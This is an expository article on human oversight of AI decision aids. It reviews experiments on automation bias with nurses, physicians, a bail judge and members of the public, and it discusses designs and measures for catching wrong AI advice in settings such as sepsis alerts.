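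Researchers have to compare decisions on the same cases with and without the aid to tell whether people share its errors because the cases are hard or because it influenced them. The flight-planning experiment allows a rough comparison. Among pilots who received no suggestions, one in ten chose the computer's bad route on the third flight, where the computer was wrong, and four in ten chose the less efficient side of the storm on the second, where it was right. The pilots had trouble searching through many possible routes, while the computer could not allow for a mistaken forecast.

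This should have made them a good combination, but the automatic suggestions wasted part of the advantage. They cut poor choices on the second flight from four in ten to none, but raised them on the third from one in ten to four in ten. At these rates, if both kinds of poor choice were equally bad, automatic suggestions would be better overall as long as the computer was wrong on fewer than about 57% of flights. If flying between two thunderstorms were ten times as bad as wasting fuel, that threshold would fall to about 12%. Groups of ten pilots are too small to support either figure, but the calculation shows how strongly the answer depends on the severity of the errors that the aid introduces.

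### Whether "serial" is the right word

In a strict series system, the whole system fails if any component fails, so a wrong recommendation would always produce a wrong decision. If the person and the aid each failed independently in 10% of cases, the pair would fail in 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of cases. That is more than twice the 8.6% in the worked example, where the clinician catches half of the aid's errors.

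Real people do catch errors. Six of the ten pilots who automatically received the dangerous route rejected it. *Black Box Warning*, an article about chatbots in the treatment of infectious diseases, describes a study of clinicians who received automated readings of electrocardiograms. Some readings wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. This harm is serious, but the result also implies that clinicians did not accept the wrong diagnosis in the other three-quarters of cases.

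The word "serial" is a poor description of how the errors combine. Engineers have a more accurate term, "dependent failure", which covers any components whose failures are not independent, whether or not one failure always causes the other. "Serial" does describe the order in which people often use information, with the advice coming first and feeding into the person's judgement.

A hospital that treated clinicians and the aid as independent would overestimate the protection that clinicians provide. If it treated them as a strict series system, it would give clinicians no credit for catching errors and might conclude that their review was useless. If it treats the failures as dependent, it needs to know 1 − a, the share of the aid's errors that clinicians catch while using the aid.

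### Four conditions for a better team

The National Academies committee did not conclude that people should work without AI. It wanted teams that perform better than either the person or the AI system alone, and in its judgement this will not happen unless people can do four things:

- understand and predict the AI system's behaviour
- develop an appropriate level of trust in it
- make accurate decisions based on its input
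- exert control over it in a timely and appropriate manner.

The first two conditions help people recognise which advice to doubt, so in the formula they lower a without raising b. Timely control matters because a clinician needs to catch a wrong recommendation before the patient receives the drug. The third condition, making accurate decisions with the aid's input, is less useful as guidance because it is most of what success means for the team.

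The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, because a clinician could meet all four reasonably well and still do worse than a very accurate aid. The committee based them on its own judgement, not on an experiment that compared teams with and without each one.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to calling an AI system a teammate. He argues that the word may mislead users about what the system can do, and prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear that people remain in control. The National Academies committee agreed that current systems fall well short of good teammates but kept the term, partly because it draws attention to how much the members depend on each other. It also argued that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' separate performances. That holds whichever term one prefers, so a hospital cannot learn a or b by testing the aid and the clinicians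 separately.

### Authority without independence

The same committee held that the person should generally have authority over the AI system, because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and work more effectively when they are highly engaged in a task. The committee also expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future, but it made this forecast before the recent rapid progress in AI.

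A judge can have the final say on bail even if the risk score in the file has already shaped her view of the defendant. Her authority makes her answerable for the decision, but she is not an independent check on the score. Formal authority may also give a person little control. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies committee concluded that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, enough time to do so, an adequate understanding of the situation and the ability to predict how the system will behave.

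The committee's own evidence complicates the practical argument for human authority, which, unlike the ethical argument, depends on error rates. People are supposed to take over in situations the AI system cannot handle, but those are also the situations in which its advice is most likely to be wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice was especially harmful when the icing was unfamiliar to the pilots. A hospital that relies on its clinicians to step in for unusual patients therefore needs to measure how well they do so when the aid has given them a wrong answer.

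## What experiments show when professionals are given AI advice

The National Academies committee based its finding on experiments, some of them small, with older decision-support software. Researchers have since tested nurses, physicians, a judge and members of the public, in several cases with large language models. Their results give rough values for the error rates in the team-error formula.

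### How much wrong advice harms

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published one of the larger experiments in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each judged ten historical patient cases on a remote monitoring display that always showed vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, the display also showed a prediction (the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care), annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither. Participants then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10.

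The researchers measured how well these ratings separated patients with an emergency from those without one. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI aid than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible if the measure is a gap between ratings. Suppose nurses without the aid rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for stable patients, a gap of 4. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4. A 100% loss would close it, so the average ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% loss would reverse it, so the nurses would be slightly more concerned about the stable patients than about the emergency patients.

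Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Participants had the evidence they needed to reject it, but they followed it anyway. Annotations shown alone had an effect similar to the prediction's, but weaker. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. A different kind of explanation might work better.

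Some of the harm occurred with patients whom unaided nurses assessed easily but the algorithm struggled with. The nurses and the algorithm should have complemented each other here, but nurses misjudged these patients too when shown a misleading prediction. Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and the researchers did not attribute this to a lack of effort.

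This strongly supports the National Academies' view that people who have seen a recommendation are not an independent check on it. It is weaker evidence about experienced staff, because 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience helps, and no participant could examine a patient. The experiment also doesn't show how often a real aid would make such misleading predictions, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether the aid would help or harm on average.

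Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) summarises two minimum requirements that Morey and his colleagues drew from the results. Evaluators should test people and the aid together, and they should include cases where the aid performs well, moderately and badly. A random sample of patients would rarely meet the second requirement. If a hospital tested its clinicians on 500 patients, ten of whom had sepsis, an aid with 90% sensitivity would miss about one of the ten. The hospital would learn almost nothing about how clinicians cope with missed cases unless it deliberately added more. The researchers also warn against relying on fixing each failure that a test reveals, because other failures will remain. They want evaluations to focus on helping professionals notice and recover from errors that nobody predicted.

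Physicians are also vulnerable to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

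These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the sound half, it got the leading diagnosis wrong in about 38% of the cases with an inserted error, compared with 9.5% after good advice. If the sepsis hospital's clinicians responded the same way, about 77 of the aid's 200 missed cases would go untreated, and the hospital can tolerate only 10.

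The 38% estimate may still be too low for people who read the wrong advice. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the others could not be misled.

The gap of about 29 percentage points is not comparable to the National Academies' range of 30–60%, though it is close to the bottom of that range. The committee compared wrong advice with no advice, while this trial compared it with good advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have on their own.

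*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a later trial that used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each saw recommendations for six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured warning light based on ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians without the warnings evidently could have done better, but the trial doesn't show how much the faulty advice harmed their performance, because nobody received error-free advice in all six cases or worked without AI.

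The researchers inserted the errors in both trials, so the results depend little on how accurate the models were. A better model gives wrong advice less often, but neither trial provides evidence that people become better at catching the errors that remain.

### Whether a team beats its better member

If bad advice can do this much damage, a person working with AI may do worse than one of them would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they converted each one to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

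Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). By the usual standards, the gain is medium to large and the loss is small. The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do in most assisted decisions.

Teams of people and AI outperformed either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so in those cases they were often overruling advice that was more accurate than their own judgment.

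Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

On the bird photographs, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and the team only 10%. People must therefore have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also rejected some of its correct answers. On the reviews, the team was wrong more often than the AI. For every 100 reviews, people must have changed at least four correct answers into wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, a hypothesis that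 fits both results.

Explanations made no significant difference across the pooled experiments, which agrees with the nursing study. The type of participant and whether participants saw the AI's confidence also made no significant difference.

The pooled experiments ended in mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about physicians using chatbots. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their performance, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

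Access to the model helped much more in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan that 58 physicians completed. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The model alone scored 11.5 points above the assisted physicians, so access closed roughly 70% of the gap of about 39 points between unassisted physicians and the model.

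The researchers concluded that physicians need AI education, but their trial did not test this because all the physicians had received the training, including those who worked without the model. The physicians may have gained more than those in the Goh trial because of the training, or because their low unassisted scores left more room to improve. In both trials, physicians with access to a model did no better than the model alone.

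That comparison favours the model, however, because the description of each imaginary patient already contained the relevant facts. In a clinic, gathering those facts is a large part of the work.

### Losing information between person and chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested AI medical assistance when the user has to supply the facts. Their 1,298 participants were UK adults, not medical professionals. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search.

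When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse at choosing the right action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

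Conversations failed at two points. First, users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. As a result, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, users barely filtered out the chatbots' wrong suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions that users finally listed were correct.

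The chatbots also responded inconsistently. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Conventional tests did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When the researchers had language models play the patients, these simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly.

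All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. The sepsis aid avoids part of the problem because it takes its inputs directly from the patient's record. A clinician using a chatbot lacks that advantage, although medical training should make it easier to recognise which symptoms matter.

### A judge who often disagreed with the score

Advice can also have little effect because the person rejects much of it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge either required cash bail or released the defendant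 on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and not in another 943.

The researchers' counts show how far the recommendation changed the decisions:

| Recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

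The judge's decisions matched the AI's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it, compared with 69.9% when the judge didn't. Seeing the recommendation made the judge more likely to require cash bail when the AI recommended it and less likely when it didn't. The share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed, at about 25% in both groups.

It is hard to measure whether these decisions were right, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues got around it by using the random assignment, which should give both groups of cases the same share of people who would offend if released. They could then count how many released defendants in each group did offend. If the count was lower in one group, the judge must have set bail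 for correspondingly more of the would-be offenders there. The same reasoning works for people who would not have offended. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the aid, but not the error rates themselves.

The study found no significant difference. Replacing the judge with the recommendation would have increased errors for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have made the decisions less accurate. The data were interim and came from a single county.

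Other courts show a similar pattern. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concluded from a broad but not exhaustive review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. One review they cite covered six pretrial tools and found areas under the curve of 0.64 to 0.73. The area under the curve is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend (or miss court) higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

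Frequent disagreement with a tool this weak may be sensible. Judges also have information that the tool doesn't use, such as whether a defendant shows remorse, though some of it is irrelevant. They may have other aims, including deterrence, so a decision against the score doesn't always mean they assess the risk differently. Most of these tools use simple statistical formulas, and judges might respond quite differently to a more accurate system.

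The trial supports the National Academies' finding in one respect, since the recommendation influenced the judge's decisions. But the influence was far weaker than in the nursing study and did not measurably reduce accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who was more accurate alone, how often the advice was wrong and what users could check it against:

| Decision | More accurate alone | Wrong advice | Evidence available to the user | Result with advice |
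|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | People | 27% of cases | The photograph | Better than either alone |
| Hotel reviews | AI | 27% of cases | The text, which people judged poorly | Better than people, worse than AI |
| Nursing | Neither in all cases | Varied from case to case | Vital signs and test results | Better or much worse, depending on the prediction |
| Diagnosis, unaltered advice | Model | Not set by the researchers | Case description and usual references | No clear gain in one trial, a large gain in another |
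| Diagnosis, inserted errors | Not compared | Half of cases | Case description and usual references | Worse than with unaltered advice |
| Public using chatbots | Model, if given the full scenario | 66% of suggested conditions | The scenario and general knowledge | No better than usual methods, or worse |
| Bail | Judge | Not directly observable | Case file and hearing | No clear change |

The pooled average suggests that teams rarely beat their better member, which could mean that an organisation should usually pick either the person or the AI. But the average leaves out real differences between experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues estimated account for 97.7% of the variation in results, with chance accounting for the rest. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because researchers pick the better member after seeing both scores and so sometimes pick the one that was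 merely lucky.

The other reading is that results depend on the task. The bird and hotel experiments are good evidence for this, because Cabrera and colleagues got opposite results with the same AI accuracy and interface. This reading is the better guide for a hospital or court considering a particular aid. It also explains why the pessimistic reading holds mainly when the AI is more accurate than the person.

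That situation is likely to become more common as models improve. These physician trials all used models that are no longer current, the most recent being ChatGPT-5.1, so their results may understate what today's models can do alone. They provide less evidence about how people respond to the models' errors.

The right comparison also depends on whether a person must make the decision. If the law requires a clinician or judge to decide, the useful comparison is between that person's decisions with and without the aid. In the pooled experiments, people made better decisions with the aid on average. If an agency could automate the decision, it should also compare the person and AI together with the AI alone.

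Being able to check the advice seems necessary for a good result, but it is not enough. People could see the birds for themselves and corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but the nurses followed misleading predictions even though they could see the vital signs. The sepsis clinicians are closer to the nurses' position, because the evidence that the system should have raised an alert may be a slow change in a long record that nobody has a particular reason to open.

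Nearly all of these results come from simulated decisions. Trials with real patients have begun, including one in 16 Kenyan clinics described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

### Speed, confidence and trust

An aid that improves decisions does not necessarily save time. Physicians in the Pakistani trial scored far higher with the model but took about as long per case (604 seconds with it and 635 without), a difference well within chance. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians took 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, a small gap for a trial of 50 people. A hospital that buys an aid to save clinicians' time needs to measure time separately from decision quality.

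Experiments should measure time with a clock, because people can misjudge how long their work takes. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether users can catch errors. Bean and colleagues describe participants who judged a chatbot's advice partly by how confident it seemed. Raees and Papangelis argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that measuring users' trust does not show whether they rely on an aid appropriately. Agreement with the aid is also ambiguous, because a clinician who accepted every recommendation from an aid that was right 95% of the time would also be right 95% of the time but would catch none of its errors.

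In their review, Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, and 20 of these tested novices. Many of the studies also tried to improve reliance, for example by adding explanations. These changes helped in seven studies, made reliance worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

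## Designing human oversight so that wrong advice is caught

The hospital needs its clinicians to catch 95% of the sepsis cases that the aid misses, and telling them to be careful is unlikely to achieve that. An engineer would treat their oversight like any other component and specify its inputs, task and failure rate. Here the task is to find patients who have sepsis but had no alert, and the failure rate is the share of them that the clinicians also miss.

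*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. It defines the effectiveness of oversight as the resulting reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, a clinician who signs every recommendation and prevents no harm is not providing effective oversight.

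The framework sets three increasingly demanding standards. Handover requires a person to take over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to recognise bad output and decide whether to override it, and the hospital's 95% target applies to this standard. Synergy requires the person to rely on the system appropriately, to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

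Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a clinician might treat a patient despite the lack of an alert. In the systemic layer, a safety officer might study months of missed cases and have the threshold changed. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. The hospital needs the systemic layer because a clinician who sees one patient at a time can't tell that misses have doubled since the laboratory bought a new analyser.

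The framework is conceptual and was written after a 2025 research seminar. Its creators tried a template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These trials tested whether the template was practical, not whether it reduced errors.

### What an overseer needs

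To catch wrong advice, an overseer needs information that the decision aid lacks, enough time, the skill to interpret the evidence, the authority to override the aid and a reason to use that authority. For example, a clinician who sees only the aid's score and the blood results that produced it has little chance of noticing that the laboratory mixed up two samples, but she may notice at once if she can examine the patient.

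Noticing a problem helps only if the overseer can act on it. At the National Academies' 2024 workshop on human and organisational factors, Missy Cummings of George Mason University described a case in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) records her remarks, which, like the other speakers' doubts about oversight, were personal views.

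*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when experts move from doing a task to overseeing it. In the study, 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began regrading everything but soon found this inefficient and frustrating. One participant said the format of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits.

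Participants then looked for ways to check fewer answers. Some focused on answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and others on students close to failing. Some considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun. One participant felt bad about taking marks away, and another preferred to look for students whom the AI had failed unfairly. Overseers with these preferences would probably correct harsh marks more often than generous ones. The workshops can't confirm this, because they were about how graders worked and felt, not how many of the AI's errors they caught.

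The participants' designs tried to discourage regrading. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each test, and one also separated finding errors from correcting them. The hospital faces the same problem on a larger scale. If clinicians spent five minutes reassessing each of the 88,400 patients without an alert, this would take about 7,400 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs.

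### When the advice arrives

People tend to anchor on a score they have seen, so the hospital could ask clinicians to decide before it shows them the aid's output. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and decided again.

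The initial decision is an opinion that the aid has not influenced. Suppose again that a clinician and an aid each err in 10% of cases, independently, so that both are wrong in 1% and they disagree in 18%. If a senior colleague settles every disagreement and gets 80% of them right, the error rate is 1% + 3.6% = 4.6%. It was 8.6% in the earlier example, where the clinician saw the advice first. If hard cases make the clinician's and the aid's errors overlap as much as in the X-ray example, the error rate with a senior colleague is about 5%.

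This arrangement takes a lot of staff time. In 100,000 decisions a year, the colleague would have to settle about 18,000 disagreements, or nearly 50 a day. The clinician also has to make a real decision every time, but may enter a quick guess if they know the aid's answer is coming.

We know less than we might expect about how much it helps to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide first and four showed them the advice from the start, so about 18 used only the decision-first order. That order lets researchers measure how often people change their minds, but a study that uses only one order cannot show which order produces better decisions.

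In medical imaging, a second reader is an aid that shows its marks after the person has finished, and a concurrent reader shows them from the beginning. Suppose the hospital's clinicians would miss 300 of the 2,000 sepsis cases without the aid. If the aid acted as a second reader, found 90% of those 300 and persuaded the clinicians each time, 30 would still be missed, compared with 200 for the aid alone and three times the hospital's limit. This result also depends on no clinician dropping a correct suspicion because the aid raised no alert, so the hospital should let a second reader add cases but not remove them. This rule would cause more false alarms, because patients would receive treatment if either the clinician suspected sepsis or the aid flagged it.

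In concurrent reading, the reviewer sees the AI's output while first examining the case, which avoids the need for a second look. But this offers little protection against being influenced by wrong output. The nurses who followed misleading predictions saw them alongside the vital signs, and people have overlooked targets that software failed to highlight.

Triage, in which the aid's output determines which cases people examine or in what order, saves the most work but can also do the most damage. If clinicians assessed only the 11,600 patients with alerts, they would skip 88% of patients and catch none of the 200 cases the aid missed. They can avoid this by using the score only to decide whom to see first, as long as they eventually see everyone.

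Triage also changes the work left for people. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the workshop about a call centre that automated its easy calls. Staff then handled one demanding call after another, and their stress and anxiety increased. Clinicians who received only difficult cases might tire in the same way.

### What the screen shows

Users who see several options have to compare them rather than just accept or reject a single recommendation. In the flight-planning experiment, seeing one suggested route narrowed what pilots examined. But a longer list doesn't guarantee a good choice. In a study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public barely filtered the conditions that chatbots suggested. A list may also look complete when it omits the right answer.

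A second opinion is another way to prompt comparison, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved reliance. The benefit should depend on the opinion's source, because two aids built on the same model may make the same mistake, and their agreement could make the mistake more convincing. *More Isn't Always Better* examined the pressure to conform by having several AIs advise the same person in turn.

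Showing the aid's confidence is meant to direct attention to doubtful cases. The only study in the review's uncertainty category found no effect on appropriate reliance. The physicians who saw benchmark accuracy and coloured warning lights together scored higher, but the trial can't show which one helped.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which cases to review. The graders wanted to start with the AI's least confident answers. Suppose the hospital reviewed the 10% of patients without alerts whose scores were closest to the threshold, and 120 of the 200 missed cases were among them. About one in 74 of these patients would have sepsis, compared with one in 442 of all patients without an alert. But the review would leave out the other 80 cases, eight times the hospital's limit, because the aid had confidently scored those patients as safe. Some reviews should therefore cover a random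 sample of confident scores.

Explanations give the user something to check, but this helps only if checking the explanation is easier than solving the case and faulty explanations tend to accompany faulty answers. Neither condition is guaranteed. Raees and Papangelis point out that a correct prediction may come with a wrong explanation, and a wrong prediction with a plausible one.

Neither the pooled experiments nor the nursing study found a significant benefit from adding explanations. In the review, explanations that cite similar examples or highlight influential inputs had no clear effect, and some studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. Explanations that reason from a rule to the case did better, but that result comes from a single study. The hospital has good reason to show which blood results drove a score, since this might expose a faulty sample, but it should not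 count the display as a safeguard until it has measured the effect.

### Giving people a reason to check

People weigh the effort of checking advice against the likely benefit. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people rely less blindly on AI when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Forcing prompts make users think before accepting advice, for example by requiring a reason or delaying the recommendation. They are one of the better-supported methods, since a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that they can reduce over-reliance.

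The prompt has to make the reviewer question the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* required participants to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, which confirmed that they had read the explanation. A clinician could pass the same check without doubting the AI's score. Asking her for the strongest evidence against the score would be more useful.

A prompt attached to an alert also doesn't help catch missed cases, because those patients have no alert. At 30 seconds each, prompts on all 11,600 alerts would take about 97 hours a year, while prompts for the 88,400 patients without alerts would take about 737. The hospital might limit the prompts for patients without alerts to those with one worrying sign. It would also have to check that clinicians don't start clicking through the prompts out of habit.

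Holding people accountable for outcomes gives them another reason to check AI output. Cummings told the workshop that she lets her students use language models for homework but marks them down for false citations and misinformation. Her example is an anecdote from her own teaching rather than a test of the method. Accountability can also distort behaviour. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI-based system would record their mistakes. Banks warned that rewarding accident-free work can discourage people from reporting accidents.

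If a hospital punishes clinicians who wrongly override the aid but excuses those who wrongly follow it, following it becomes the safer choice for them. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can have the same effect by rewarding people who accept outputs quickly. The hospital should review both kinds of error, and staff should be able to report their own mistakes without fear.

Training could teach users where to look for errors. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that users need guidance and training on when to override AI advice. The Pakistani trial with inserted errors showed that general AI training is not enough. The hospital could instead use its own failure list and have clinicians practise on cases with unusual symptoms or late blood results. David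 Bates of Harvard University and Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation, preferred active training to lectures.

Clinicians who practised only on the aid's mistakes might start to ignore its good advice, so the exercises should include cases it gets right. Raees and Papangelis list a poor impression of the AI among the influences that made reliance worse, citing a study in which users debugged an AI system. The hospital would also have to update the exercises whenever a new version of the aid made different mistakes.

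### Measuring appropriate reliance

The hospital has to measure reliance to find out whether any of these designs works, and the common measures can give very different impressions of the same behaviour. Suppose a clinician judges 1,000 cases, sees the aid's answer for each and decides again. Each case has two possible answers, and the clinician's first answers and the aid's answers are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently. Both are right in 810 cases and both are wrong in 10. In 90 cases only the aid is right, and the clinician switches to its answer in 72 of them. In another 90 only the clinician is right, and she keeps her answer in 54. She never changes her answer when the aid agrees with her.

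| Measure | What it counts | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Correct final decisions | 93.6% | Whether the advice helped or harmed |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice | 92.8% | Whether the advice was right |
| Switching | Decisions changed after the advice | 10.8% | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed | 46 of 100 (46%) | Whether the clinician would have erred anyway |
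| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected | 18 of 900 (2%) | The harm done by wrong advice |
| Relative AI reliance | Initial errors corrected by following right advice | 72 of 90 (80%) | Cases where the clinician was right at first |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct initial decisions kept despite wrong advice | 54 of 90 (60%) | Cases where both were wrong at first |

The clinician's final accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 90% for her or the aid alone, but she still follows almost half of the aid's wrong advice. When there are only two possible answers, a in the team-error formula is the over-reliance rate and b is the under-reliance rate, so her final error rate is 0.10 × 0.46 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 6.4%.

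The relative measures come closest to showing whether a person can tell good advice from bad, because they consider only cases in which the person and the aid initially disagreed. But they require people to decide before seeing the advice, so the results may not hold in a hospital where clinicians see the advice first. They also require many cases. If the aid erred 1% of the time, 1,000 cases would include about nine in which the aid was wrong and the clinician was initially right.

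Another approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, classifies all eight combinations of right or wrong initial decision, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental. It includes cases where the clinician and the aid are both wrong at first, which matter greatly for missed sepsis. None of these counts weighs errors by severity, and all assume that each answer is clearly right or wrong, which text from a generative system often is not.

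### The case against mandatory oversight

Many laws expect people to supervise AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act as examples. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection such policies promise. He says the policies still reassure officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that should have faced more scrutiny and can then avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

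Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes scapegoat individual overseers for failures that designers or managers caused. Givens told the workshop that a human in the loop must not become a "fig leaf" that prevents accountability for the design of AI tools, as TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say* reported.

Pilots and clinicians have rejected a good deal of wrong advice, so Green goes too far if he means that people provide no protection against an algorithm's errors. But his conclusion about policy doesn't depend on that claim. If officials catch half of an algorithm's errors and their agency acts as though they catch nearly all of them, the agency will still approve a system it ought to reject. The agency could answer Green by measuring the share of errors officials catch before it adopts the algorithm, but a rule that only requires a person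 to be present doesn't make it do so.

At the closing session of a workshop described in the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that AI should not make consequential decisions about people unless someone can fully explain the reasoning and those affected can meaningfully contest it. He also wanted to prohibit systems that nobody can control after deployment. Ravi Parikh of the University of Pennsylvania disagreed with his call for constant human control and thought autonomous systems could bring significant benefits if experts informed their design and tailored them to their purpose.

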